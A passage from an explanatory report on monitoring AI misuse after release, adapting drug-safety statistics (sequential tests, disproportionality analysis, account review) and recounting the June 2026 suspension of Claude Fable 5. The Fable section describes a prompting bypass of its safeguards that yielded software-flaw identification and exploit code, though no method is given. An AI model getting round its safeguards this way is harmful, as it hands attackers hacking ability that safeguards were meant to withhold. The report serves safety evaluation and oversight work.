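Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the accounts that produced a harmful output. If they review *n* accounts and find none, the upper limit on the share of such accounts is 3/(0.8 × *n*).

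| Upper limit wanted | Accounts to review | Hours of work at two hours each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 200 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,750 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 18,750 | 37,500 |

Reviewing 750 accounts therefore gives the same limit as waiting for reports from all 20,000 with 6% sensitivity and half of cases surfaced. The review counts harmful outputs rather than completed frauds, but its limit also applies to frauds that depend on those outputs. It doesn't cover users who haven't yet begun misusing the model.

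A random sample also reduces the problem of similar users. If the 20,000 accounts belong to 400 organisations, a sample of 750 spread evenly across them includes about two from each. With an ICC of 0.05, the design effect falls from 3.45 to about 1.05.

Random review can also measure how much the classifiers miss, which otherwise requires seeded cases or capture-recapture. Suppose the classifiers flag 400 of the 20,000 accounts, and reviewers confirm 40 of those as cases. The reviewers then read 1,000 of the 19,600 unflagged accounts and find two more. Scaled up, this suggests about 39 cases among the unflagged accounts, so the classifiers caught roughly half of the total:

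40 / (40 + 39) = 51%

With only two cases in the sample, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 22% to 89%. The developer could narrow the interval by reviewing more of the accounts where it expects misuse, such as those doing security work, and giving each one less weight in the estimate.

The design does not help with *k*, because a random sample of vetted users is still vetted. Its main weakness is that it fails to catch misuse that looks ordinary even to someone who reads everything, such as the dating apps whose instructions resembled those of an honest companion service. Reviewers also cannot read conversations that the developer did not keep.

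### Linking records from different organisations

Records of who took a drug and who later fell ill are often in different databases. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search such records, and in 2009 the agency began a pilot of what became Sentinel. Insurers and healthcare providers keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run on their own computers, and they return mostly totals instead of patients' records. By linking prescriptions to later diagnoses, investigators can find harms that no doctor reported.

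Sentinel's pilot helped the FDA interpret reports about dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After approving the drug in 2010, the agency received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the old standard treatment. In the linked records, however, new users of warfarin bled about twice as often as new users of dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily with dabigatran because it was new. This first comparison was not conclusive because it made little allowance for differences between patients. A later study of more than 134,000 older Americans found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

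An AI version would connect at least three sets of records. Developers know what their models produced, cloud providers know which customers reach a model through their platforms, and banks, police and victims know about the harm. They would all have to use the same case definitions, keep records long enough to match them, and have legal permission to compare them. The records of AI use and of harm would also need to share details, such as a fraudster's web address or the wording of an email. As with Sentinel, a bank could send a query to each developer and get back only the matches or a total.

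Linking would mostly raise *s*. In the earlier fraud example, investigators traced only 30% of reported frauds to the model. If linked records raised that figure to 80%, overall sensitivity would rise from 6% to 16%, and the limit would fall from one case in 200 accounts to one in 530. Stored records can also raise *F*, because investigators may recognise a harm years after the model produced the output.

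The main problem is that the search can link a fraud to the wrong account or miss a link. If a bank submits 400 frauds and each has a 1% chance of matching an innocent account, the search will produce about four false cases, enough to outnumber the real ones in a small stage. The search can also miss criminals who give each service different details or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

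### Working back from known incidents

In a case-control study, investigators start with people who have already suffered a harm and compare their past exposures with those of similar people who have not. The first study to link DES to cancer used this design, as did one of the studies that confirmed RotaShield's risk. This design needs far fewer people than following everyone who takes a drug. It also suits harms that are slow to appear, because the delay has already passed when the study begins.

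For AI, investigators could start with 100 successful break-ins and compare them with 200 failed attempts on similar organisations in the same months. Suppose attackers used a certain model in 30 of the successful attacks and 30 of the failed ones. The odds ratio is

(30/70) / (30/170) = 2.4

The odds of success were therefore 2.4 times as high when attackers used the model, though this may be because skilled attackers preferred it. The study cannot show whether the model led more people to attack, because that would require a comparison group of people who might have attacked but didn't, and no list of such people exists.

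Finding out which model an attacker used is even harder. Companies investigate successful break-ins more thoroughly than failed ones. If investigators recognise the model's use in 60% of the successful attacks that involved it but only 20% of the failed ones, they will count 18 successful and 6 failed attacks instead of 30 of each, and the odds ratio will rise to 7.1.

A case-control study is a poor way to judge the small first stage of a release. If one attacker in 1,000 has access to the new model, the expected number of attacks by people with access is 0.3 out of 300. The design becomes useful after a wide release, or for studying an older model that many attackers already use.

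### Comparing users with themselves

People who receive a new drug often differ from those who don't. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995 to study vaccines, avoids this problem by comparing periods in the same person's life. It includes only people who experienced the harm and tests whether the harm occurred more often in the weeks after a dose than at other times.

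A developer could use it for accounts that switch from an old model to a new one. Suppose it observes accounts for 180 days with the old model and 90 with the new one. It finds 40 accounts with one case each, 14 during the old model's period and 26 during the new one's. The rate is 3.7 times as high with the new model:

(26/90) / (14/180) = 3.7

A user's lasting traits, such as dishonesty, affect both periods equally, so they cannot explain the difference. This removes the background rate without a separate comparison group. It does not reveal *k* or how common misuse is, because it leaves out accounts without a case.

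The method assumes that a harm does not change the person's later exposure or end the period of observation. This assumption can fail in vaccine studies, because a doctor may refuse to vaccinate a child who has just been ill. It also fails whenever a developer bans a user for misuse.

Suppose the new model has no effect on misuse. In a large group of accounts, 30 misuse the old model during its 180 days, and another 15 misuse the new one during its 90, so the rate is the same in both periods. But the developer bans the first 30, so they never receive the new model. If analysts look only at accounts that received it, they will find no earlier cases and 15 later ones, and the ratio of the new rate to the old will be infinite. Ending each record on the day of the ban doesn't fix this, because the 30 accounts then have no time on the new model to compare.

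The developer can avoid most of this error by setting every account's switching date in advance and keeping banned accounts in the analysis with their planned dates. It would then count 30 cases over 180 days and 15 over 90, which is the same rate. This works only if few accounts misuse the model, so that bans remove a small share of potential cases. Statisticians have developed other corrections, but they rest on further assumptions. The comparison can also be distorted if someone publishes a bypass during the second period, since the rate would have risen even without the switch.

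### Randomising the order of access

A developer that cannot admit everyone at once can choose the first users by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. A new bypass or a wave of fraud would affect both groups over the same weeks.

Researchers in Guinea used this approach in 2015 to test an Ebola vaccine. For each new patient, they identified the patient's contacts and the contacts of those people. They randomly chose whether to offer each group the vaccine immediately or after 21 days. From the tenth day onward, there were no cases among people vaccinated immediately and 16 in the groups that had to wait.

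A model release would usually need more people. As calculated earlier, detecting a doubling from one fraud per 10,000 accounts takes 390,000 accounts in each group. The design is practical for more common events. If one account in 200 uses the old model for spam, the developer needs about 7,800 accounts per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. The developer can apply the same classifier to both models' outputs.

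Randomising among vetted applicants does not change *k*. To raise it, the developer could hold a second lottery for ordinary customers and admit the winners without vetting. If *k* is 1/50, the 20,000 vetted accounts provide as much evidence as 400 members of the public, whereas 1,000 lottery winners might provide almost as much as 1,000 members of the public. Comparing spam rates in the two groups would also let the developer estimate *k*, though only for spam. But the lottery admits the people whom vetting was meant to exclude, so it is unsuitable for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

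The main problem with comparing users who have access to users still waiting for it is that some of the waiting users can get access through others. Suppose the new model doubles the spam rate from 0.5% to 1%, but a fifth of the waiting users borrow access from someone who has it. The waiting group's rate rises to 0.6%, and the model appears to increase spam by only two-thirds. The comparison also ends when the waiting group gets access, so it cannot detect harms that take longer than the wait to appear.

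### Analysing logs without reading them

Developers can look for patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

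Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also exposed a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. Comparing Clio's results with those of the safety classifiers showed that the classifiers missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged harmless conversations, including questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

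This kind of analysis raises *s* for misuse that many accounts have in common, and it lets a developer cover every account it keeps data for, not only a sample. But the privacy protections hide rare cases. If the system discards groups with fewer than 50 accounts, misuse by one account in 5,000 will never appear in a 20,000-account stage, because only four accounts are involved. Accuracy is also a problem, because a 6% error matters little when estimating how many people ask about cooking but is 300 times as large as a misuse rate of one in 5,000.

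Adding random noise to published totals has a similar drawback. A strict setting of differential privacy, a mathematical standard for such noise, can shift a count by ten on average. That would hardly affect a total of 10,000, but nobody could tell zero cases from five. Developers can therefore use these methods to discover new kinds of misuse and decide where to look more closely, but finding nothing is weak evidence that rare harms are absent.

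### The privacy objection

People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies give them trade secrets. When reviewers read randomly chosen accounts, strangers see some of this even though the developer has no reason to suspect the users. If reviewers read 750 accounts to confirm that fewer than one in 200 is misused, at least 746 of those accounts will probably belong to innocent people. Knowing that someone might read their conversations could also discourage users from asking for help they need.

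Because early access is optional, a developer can make review a condition of joining and explain it beforehand. That is a reasonable justification for review when a security company tests a powerful model for a few weeks. It is weaker when an employer requires someone to use the model, and it does not cover patients or customers who don't know that users are discussing them.

The developer can also reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. Software can remove names before review, and reviewers can begin with summaries and open the full text only when something looks suspicious. The developer can log what each reviewer opens, forbid other uses of the material and let an outside auditor check. With these measures, reviewers detect somewhat less misuse, since summaries may omit the detail that reveals a crime. The developer can measure this loss by planting test cases.

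Letting users opt out of review is the most respectful option, but misusers will be the most likely to opt out. If 10% of accounts opt out and they include half of the misusers, a review of the rest will miss at least half of the misusers. Even without an opt-out, announcing the review may drive misusers away until the wider release, which lowers *k*. Secret review would avoid that, but it would betray users' trust and might be illegal.

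How much intrusion is justified depends on the harm. A risk of mass casualties can justify reading some innocent people's conversations, while a risk of spam probably cannot. If the developer decides against reviewing conversations, it will detect a smaller share of misuse, and its upper limit on the misuse rate should account for that.

### Matching the design to the harm

In the table, a harm is fast if it surfaces during the stage and slow if it surfaces later. It is visible if victims or other outsiders notice it, and hidden if they don't.

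| Design | Fast harms | Slow harms | Visible harms | Hidden harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry tied to access | Good | Good if follow-up continues after access ends | Good | Poor, because misusers lie |
| Random account review | Good | Can find early preparation | Good | Good if the logs reveal intent |
| Linked records | Good if partners share data quickly | Good if they keep records long enough | Good | Poor, because nobody has recorded the harm |
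| Case-control study | Poor in a small stage | Good after wide release | Good if investigators can identify the model | Poor, because there is no incident to start from |
| Self-controlled case series | Good if banned accounts stay in the analysis | Poor | Good | Only if logs reveal the misuse |
| Randomised order of access | Good for common harms | Poor once everyone has access | Good | Only if logs reveal the misuse |
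| Privacy-preserving log analysis | Good for patterns shared by many accounts | Can find common forms of preparation | Good for common harms | Good for common patterns, poor for rare cases |

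## Judging a signal and deciding whether to widen access

When a limited release produces reports of misuse, the developer has to judge whether they point to a new problem and whether that problem should delay wider access. It may have only a dozen reports and a poor idea of how many people used the model.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Suppose outsiders have sent a developer 200 reports about its new model, 12 of them about invoice fraud. Over the same months, they have sent 4,500 reports about its older models, 90 of them about invoice fraud.

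| | Invoice fraud | Everything else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New model | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Older models | 90 | 4,410 | 4,500 |

Fraud accounts for 6% of the reports on the new model and 2% of the reports on the older ones, so the ratio is

(12/200) / (90/4,500) = 3

Drug regulators call this method disproportionality analysis and the result a proportional reporting ratio. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common set of thresholds: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from what chance would produce) of at least 4. Here the statistic is 12.6, so the pattern passes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 5.4.

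Passing the thresholds only means that someone should read the 12 reports. Four banks might each have reported the same three frauds, in which case there are three cases, not 12. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the method as a first screen because it always produces some false alarms.

The table counts reports, not users, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the new model triples the risk of fraud. If two million people use the new model and ten million use the older ones, outsiders have reported six frauds per million users of the new model and nine per million users of the older ones. In that case the new model has the lower rate of reported fraud, and its ratio is high because people have reported little else about it.

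Publicity can produce a high ratio. Suppose a newspaper describes an invoice fraud committed with the new model, and eight of the 12 reports arrive in the following week. Without those eight, the ratio falls to 1.04. The developer should not discard them on that basis alone, because the article may have helped real victims recognise what had happened to them. The developer can compare the reports from before and after the article and check whether the later ones describe older frauds.

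Other reports can also hide a real pattern, which is called masking. If the new model becomes notorious for insulting people and 400 users complain about it, fraud falls from 12 of 200 reports to 12 of 600, or 2%, and the ratio drops to 1 even though the number of frauds has not changed. A scandal about fraud with an older model would also lower the ratio, by raising the 2% used for comparison. To check for masking, the developer can repeat the calculation without the dominant group of reports or with a different comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* used a different comparison group for methylphenidate, which accounted for 51% of the reports on the drugs it compared. Methylphenidate still showed no strong signal when compared with 430,163 reports on children taking any drug, so masking by its own reports probably did not explain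 the lack of a strong signal in the first comparison.

Because of masking and underreporting, Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a disproportionate pattern as evidence of safety.

### Checking every week

A developer will look at its data before a stage ends, but each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm from random variation. Suppose the new model is no worse than the old one, and the developer applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate at each look. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* puts the chance of at least one false alarm at 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. The figure for ten looks is lower than the 40% for ten unrelated tests because each look reuses most of the data from earlier ones.

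Sequential tests solve this by demanding stronger evidence at every look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that analyses health records every week, uses one called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for comparing *c* observed cases with the number *μ* that would be expected if the product added no risk:

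*LLR* = (*μ* − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*)

*LLR* is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an increased risk explains the data than no increase does. The formula applies when *c* is larger than *μ*. Investigators raise a signal as soon as the *LLR* reaches a critical value they chose in advance.

Suppose one account in 10,000 on the developer's older model leads to a confirmed fraud within 90 days. The developer plans to monitor the new model until the expected number of frauds reaches ten, which takes 100,000 accounts followed for the full 90 days, and to ignore any pattern with fewer than three cases. The critical value for this plan is 3.06.

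| Confirmed frauds | Signal if the expected number is no higher than | Fully followed accounts at that point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.46 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8,400 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 17,800 |
| 10 | 4.07 | 40,700 |
| 15 | 7.34 | 73,400 |

After 20,000 fully followed accounts, the developer should expect two frauds. If it has confirmed six, the formula gives 2.59, which is too low to trigger the signal. A seventh raises the result to 3.77, which is high enough. A single test at the 5% level would have triggered the signal at six.

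If the new model doubles the rate, this plan has a 73% chance of detecting the increase, on average after about 41,000 accounts. If the model triples the rate, the chance is 99%, and detection takes about 23,000 accounts on average. Requiring at least three cases slightly increases the power because it allows a lower critical value. But a stage that ends at 20,000 accounts has only a 32% chance of detecting a doubling, even with a critical value calculated for its shorter length.

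If a harm has no background rate, as with harmful outputs that only the model could have produced, the developer can calculate the expected number of cases from the highest rate it would accept. A signal would then mean that the true rate is probably above that limit, but the absence of a signal would not show that the rate is below it.

### What can mislead a sequential test

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of MaxSPRT on the records of about eight million insured Americans. The test found the known harms of four out of five drugs, a group that included rofecoxib. The two drugs chosen as harmless comparisons produced no signal.

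In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people month by month, as if monitoring the vaccines at the time. Their test signalled anaphylaxis by the end of April 2021 and myocarditis by the end of September, both before Korean regulators acted. It did not signal heart attacks, which later studies have not clearly linked to the vaccines.

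Hospitals send in their claims late, so at each look the researchers reduced the expected number to match the share of claims that would have arrived. A developer needs the same correction for frauds that have not yet surfaced. Suppose it expects two frauds from its accounts, but only half of frauds surface by the day of the test. It should then compare the number of confirmed frauds with one, not two. Five confirmed frauds would give a result of 4.05 and trigger the signal. Without the correction, the result would be 1.58, too low to trigger it.

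Jeong and colleagues also tested colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that nobody had linked to the vaccines. They found no signal for it. A signal would have suggested a fault in the method. A developer could similarly track complaints that a new model should not affect, such as billing errors. If those complaints also increase, people may just be reporting more.

Better detection is a serious problem because developers usually watch new models more closely than old ones. If both models have the same true rate of fraud, but the developer finds 60% of frauds with the new model and 20% with the old one, the new model will appear to triple the rate. In that case, the plan above would raise a false alarm 99% of the time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar error in early work on the Datalink. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its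 replacement, contrary to the trial evidence. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because the project had improved its data collection. The developer can avoid this error by monitoring a group of current users of the old model in the same way as users of the new one.

Reviewers may also change their minds about old cases. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume that data stay the same once they have been analyzed. If a reviewer reclassifies three of last month's fraud cases, the test may no longer keep its false-alarm rate at the intended 5%.

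### Sequential tests on incident reports

The Korean study had records of everyone vaccinated. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show how to run sequential tests when only reports arrive. Their method requires each group's share of all users. After each report, it tests whether a group accounts for more of the reports than some multiple of that share.

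They replayed reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The version of the test they recommend detected that men aged 18 to 29 exceeded twice their expected share after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The test needed less data than researchers had originally used to find the pattern. But the replay had the benefit of hindsight, since someone first has to suspect myocarditis and collect the reports on it.

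To estimate risk from reports, the analyst has to assume something about who reports. Suppose that users who reach a model through one cloud platform make up 10% of all users but account for 30% of the fraud reports. If a fraud on that platform is as likely to be reported as the average fraud, the rate of fraud there is three times the average. If it could be up to twice as likely to be reported, the rate may be only 1.5 times the average. The analyst cannot tell from the reports alone which assumption is right.

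A second experiment used mortgage applications, because the records show which groups lenders had turned down unusually often. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from rejected applicants and tested 115 groups. To find a group with more than 1.2 times its expected share of complaints, the recommended test needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained. With the threshold at 1.8 times, it needed an average of 4,629 to 16,425. A limited release that produces a few dozen reports can therefore reveal only a very lopsided pattern.

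### Audits that can stop at any time

Red teams also face the problem of repeated looks, because they choose each attempt after seeing the result of the last one and stop when they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical methods that stay valid no matter how the tester decides when to stop.

The test works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block at least 99% of a certain kind of harmful request, and a tester suspects that the true figure is 90%. The tester starts with an imaginary $1. Each request that gets through multiplies the money by 10, the ratio of the two failure rates (10% and 1%). Each blocked request multiplies it by about 0.91, the ratio of the two block rates (90% and 99%). If the developer's claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most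 5%. If two of the first ten requests got through, the tester would have about $47 and could stop and reject the claim.

It is harder to establish that a system passes an audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until a tester has used a preset number of attempts, no such test can usefully certify that the tester will fail to find a fault. In their experiments, a tester who knew where the fault was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 attempts, but testers with poor strategies often passed systems that had a serious fault. Because the result depends on the tester's skill, a pass from an unskilled tester proves little. The testers were looking for faults that affect at least 5% of inputs, whereas most kinds of misuse involve a far smaller share of requests.

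### Was the model used, and did it add anything?

Once investigators confirm a signal, they have to establish whether the people who caused the harm used the model. For a hosted model, they can determine this from the logs, if the developer still has them. They then need to find out whether the model made a difference. For example, a fraudster may have used it to write emails that an older model, or the fraudster alone, could have written equally well.

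The developer can test whether the new model made the difference by giving the same task to older models and to people without AI. Suppose that 60% of testers complete a fraud exercise with an older public model and 75% do so with the new one. If these figures apply to real fraudsters, about 15 of every 75 frauds committed with the new model, or a fifth, would have failed without it.

Such tests fix the number of attackers in advance, so they miss people who would not have tried without the new model. They also miss time savings unless the testers work to a deadline. An attacker who can already do something slowly may do far more damage if a model lets them do it quickly.

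If a model added nothing to a fraud, withdrawing it would probably not have prevented the fraud. But the case may still show that someone got past the safeguards, and the same method might later unlock a capability that older models lack. The most prominent withdrawal of an AI model so far centred on a disagreement over how much a harmless demonstration reveals about a dangerous gap in the safeguards.

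### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on them. US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal bypass.

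Researchers at Amazon then reported a narrower prompting method. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The US government learned of the report and issued an export-control order on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

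Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration acted on national security grounds because it feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. It had some reason to worry, since only the safeguards kept the public from using one of the most capable hacking tools in existence, and outsiders had got past part of them within days. On 12 June nobody could be sure how much more of the model's abilities the method might unlock. If it exposed all of them, attackers could have done lasting damage while officials investigated.

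Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter ordering the suspension gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish", according to a column from the law firm Steptoe.

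Anthropic then tested whether Fable had added anything. Several weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic named eight models that had attempted the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce it.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the method could have produced against harder targets. Anthropic said the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the revised safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

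Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said the model's answers to attempts that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Steptoe's columnist, who had already seen Fable refuse bland questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier than before" after its return, though one user's impression can't show how much false alarms increased.

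On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Steptoe, Anthropic promised in exchange to involve the government in planning later launches, to look for weaknesses in its own security and to report misuse.

Both sides in this episode argued about what a demonstration implied, and they had no agreed way to measure it. Nobody relied on a count of misuse. Anthropic said it knew of no concerning bypass that had led to a harmful result, but few harms would have surfaced after three days anyway.

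### A scale for the severity of a bypass

Anthropic proposed such a measure when Fable returned and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure scores a bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
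| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from a bypass, while ease and discoverability affect how soon someone will use it. Anthropic said it would start deploying countermeasures against the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

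By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on capability gain and breadth. The government might have accepted those scores on 30 June, but on 12 June it would have needed someone to run the comparison with weaker models first. A scale like this is most useful if the developer has already set up such comparisons and can run them within hours.

The June proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores, and simply adding them could hide important differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, a bypass that unlocks nothing new but is trivial to use and widely known might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. One that unlocks dangerous abilities but takes great skill might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both total 12, although a government would probably worry far more about the second. Discoverability can also change overnight if someone posts the method online.

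Another problem with capability gain is that it depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the score for every bypass of Fable falls, even though attackers can do just as much harm with Fable as before. This lower score is reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw one model, but it is a poor guide to whether the total danger is acceptable, since each developer could use the others' models to justify its own.

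### A pause based on classifier quality

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

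This pause was separate from the delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

Anthropic said it paused releases because of the quality of its classifiers, not the number of people who had misused a model. A developer can measure that quality before anyone has access by running known attacks and planted cases through the classifiers, without waiting for victims to come forward or estimating how its early users differ from the public. This measure suits harms so severe that counting cases would be no use.

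A classifier can do well on known attacks and fail on new ones, so tests that use known attacks share the weaknesses of red teams. Outsiders need to know the standard for widening access and the test results to judge the decision. Otherwise, a company could lower the standard when a competitor launches without outsiders noticing.

### Rules written before the release

A developer that has spent months preparing a launch will find reasons to explain away a worrying signal. This is harder if it has already written down what would make it widen, hold or withdraw access. These rules are for a hypothetical release in which the main concern is fraud.

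| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Widen access | The upper limit allows at most 100 frauds in the next stage, reviewers find at least 70% of planted cases, red teams have found no broad bypass, and investigators have explained every signal |
| Hold access at its present level | The number of frauds crosses the sequential boundary, reviewers find less than 70% of planted cases, or testers do not yet know what a new bypass can unlock |
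| Restrict or withdraw access | A bypass gives ordinary users dangerous abilities that they could not get elsewhere, or investigators confirm a severe harm to which the model contributed |

The limit of 100 frauds also determines how large the next stage can be. Suppose the first stage had 20,000 accounts and no case, and the developer detects 40% of frauds, half of which have surfaced. Its users are a fifth as likely to commit fraud as the public. After these corrections, the stage is equivalent to 800 ordinary accounts, and the upper limit is one fraud in 267 accounts. The next stage can then admit about 26,700 members of the public:

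100 × 267 = 26,700

If better monitoring doubles the share of frauds detected, the next stage can be twice as large. This gives the developer a reason to invest in monitoring. The calculation does not cover a bypass that spreads among users, so the developer also needs a plan for blocking one quickly.

A small stage will often meet none of the conditions for widening or withdrawing access, so the rules should include a default. For a catastrophic harm, the developer should keep access restricted until it has positive evidence that the safeguards work. For spam, it can reasonably widen access unless something goes wrong.

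A signal should lead to a hold and an investigation with a deadline, not straight to withdrawal. A developer that monitors ten unrelated harms, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate for each test to 0.5% cuts that chance to about 5%. Dai and colleagues found that such a correction delayed their alarms only slightly.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) raises another choice to make in advance, between requiring a formal statistical result before acting and relying on an analyst's judgement of a cluster of reports. Judgement is faster and can catch harms that nobody thought to test for, but it is easier to skew toward the result someone wants. One compromise is to let an analyst's judgement trigger a hold, but to widen access only when the written conditions are met.

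The rules also need to add small harms together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises existing frameworks because they assess incidents one at a time. It cites the wave of non-consensual sexual images that users made with xAI's Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. On the paper's five-point scale, a single image might score 2 or 3, but the whole episode would score 4 or 5. European financial regulators already require firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A developer could likewise combine all cases that use the same bypass.

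No list of rules will anticipate everything, so someone has to be able to override the rules. The developer could let its safety staff restrict access on their own authority, but require an outside reviewer to approve any exception that widens it. Anthropic has given organisations that test AI models, such as METR, what it calls employee-like access, which would let a reviewer check the evidence. Amodei wants governments to go further and block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

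### The costs of waiting

While a developer waits, people who would have used the model well go without it. The withdrawal of the RotaShield vaccine shows how large this loss can be. Vaccinating all of the roughly four million children born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 extra cases of intussusception, but it could have prevented many of the 50,000 hospital admissions for rotavirus. The results of Merck's large trial of a replacement did not appear until 2006. Withdrawal may still have been right, since doctors hesitate to harm healthy infants and parents might have lost trust in other vaccines.

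Limited access also favours the organisations that get it first. Steptoe reports that GPT-5.6 initially went to about 20 organisations on a White House-approved list, which was not public and which nobody could apply to join. Users who cannot get a well-guarded model may turn to a similar one with weaker safeguards.

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a broader case against waiting. It argues that the greatest dangers come from AI systems that companies use internally to build more powerful ones, possibly with goals that nobody intended or that serve only a few people. Delaying public release doesn't slow that work, and it leaves society less able to react by widening the gap between what companies have and what the public knows about. A small external release such as Glasswing provides few of the benefits of a public one. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only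 if the developer also slows development and internal use.

The essay concedes that delay helps against misuse over the next few weeks or months, but considers its effect uncertain over one to five years and probably harmful after that. It also judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models to be quite low. Someone who thinks that risk is higher could accept the rest of the argument and still want to wait. The essay's main argument is about pauses that affect only the public. Anthropic's November pause went further, because the company also delayed training its next model and limited internal use of another.

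Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose the next launch requires an upper limit on the fraud rate of one in 1,000 accounts. If another month would only lower the limit from one in 267 to one in 300, the developer still could not launch. It would do better to improve its monitoring or test its safeguards directly. If a delay is instead meant to give defenders time, the developer should base its length on how fast they are installing patches.

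### What withdrawal cannot undo

A developer may launch a hosted model early because it can withdraw the model later, but withdrawal reverses only some of the effects. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours, although its customers then went without it for 19 days. But attackers keep any malware or list of software flaws the model has already produced for them. Competitors may have used its answers to train their own models, as three AI labs did with Claude. A published bypass may also work on the next model.

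A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. It can delete the official download and ask websites to remove copies, but anyone who has the file can keep using and sharing it. OpenAI could have stopped releasing GPT-2 after any of the first three sizes, but it could not have withdrawn the sizes it had already published.

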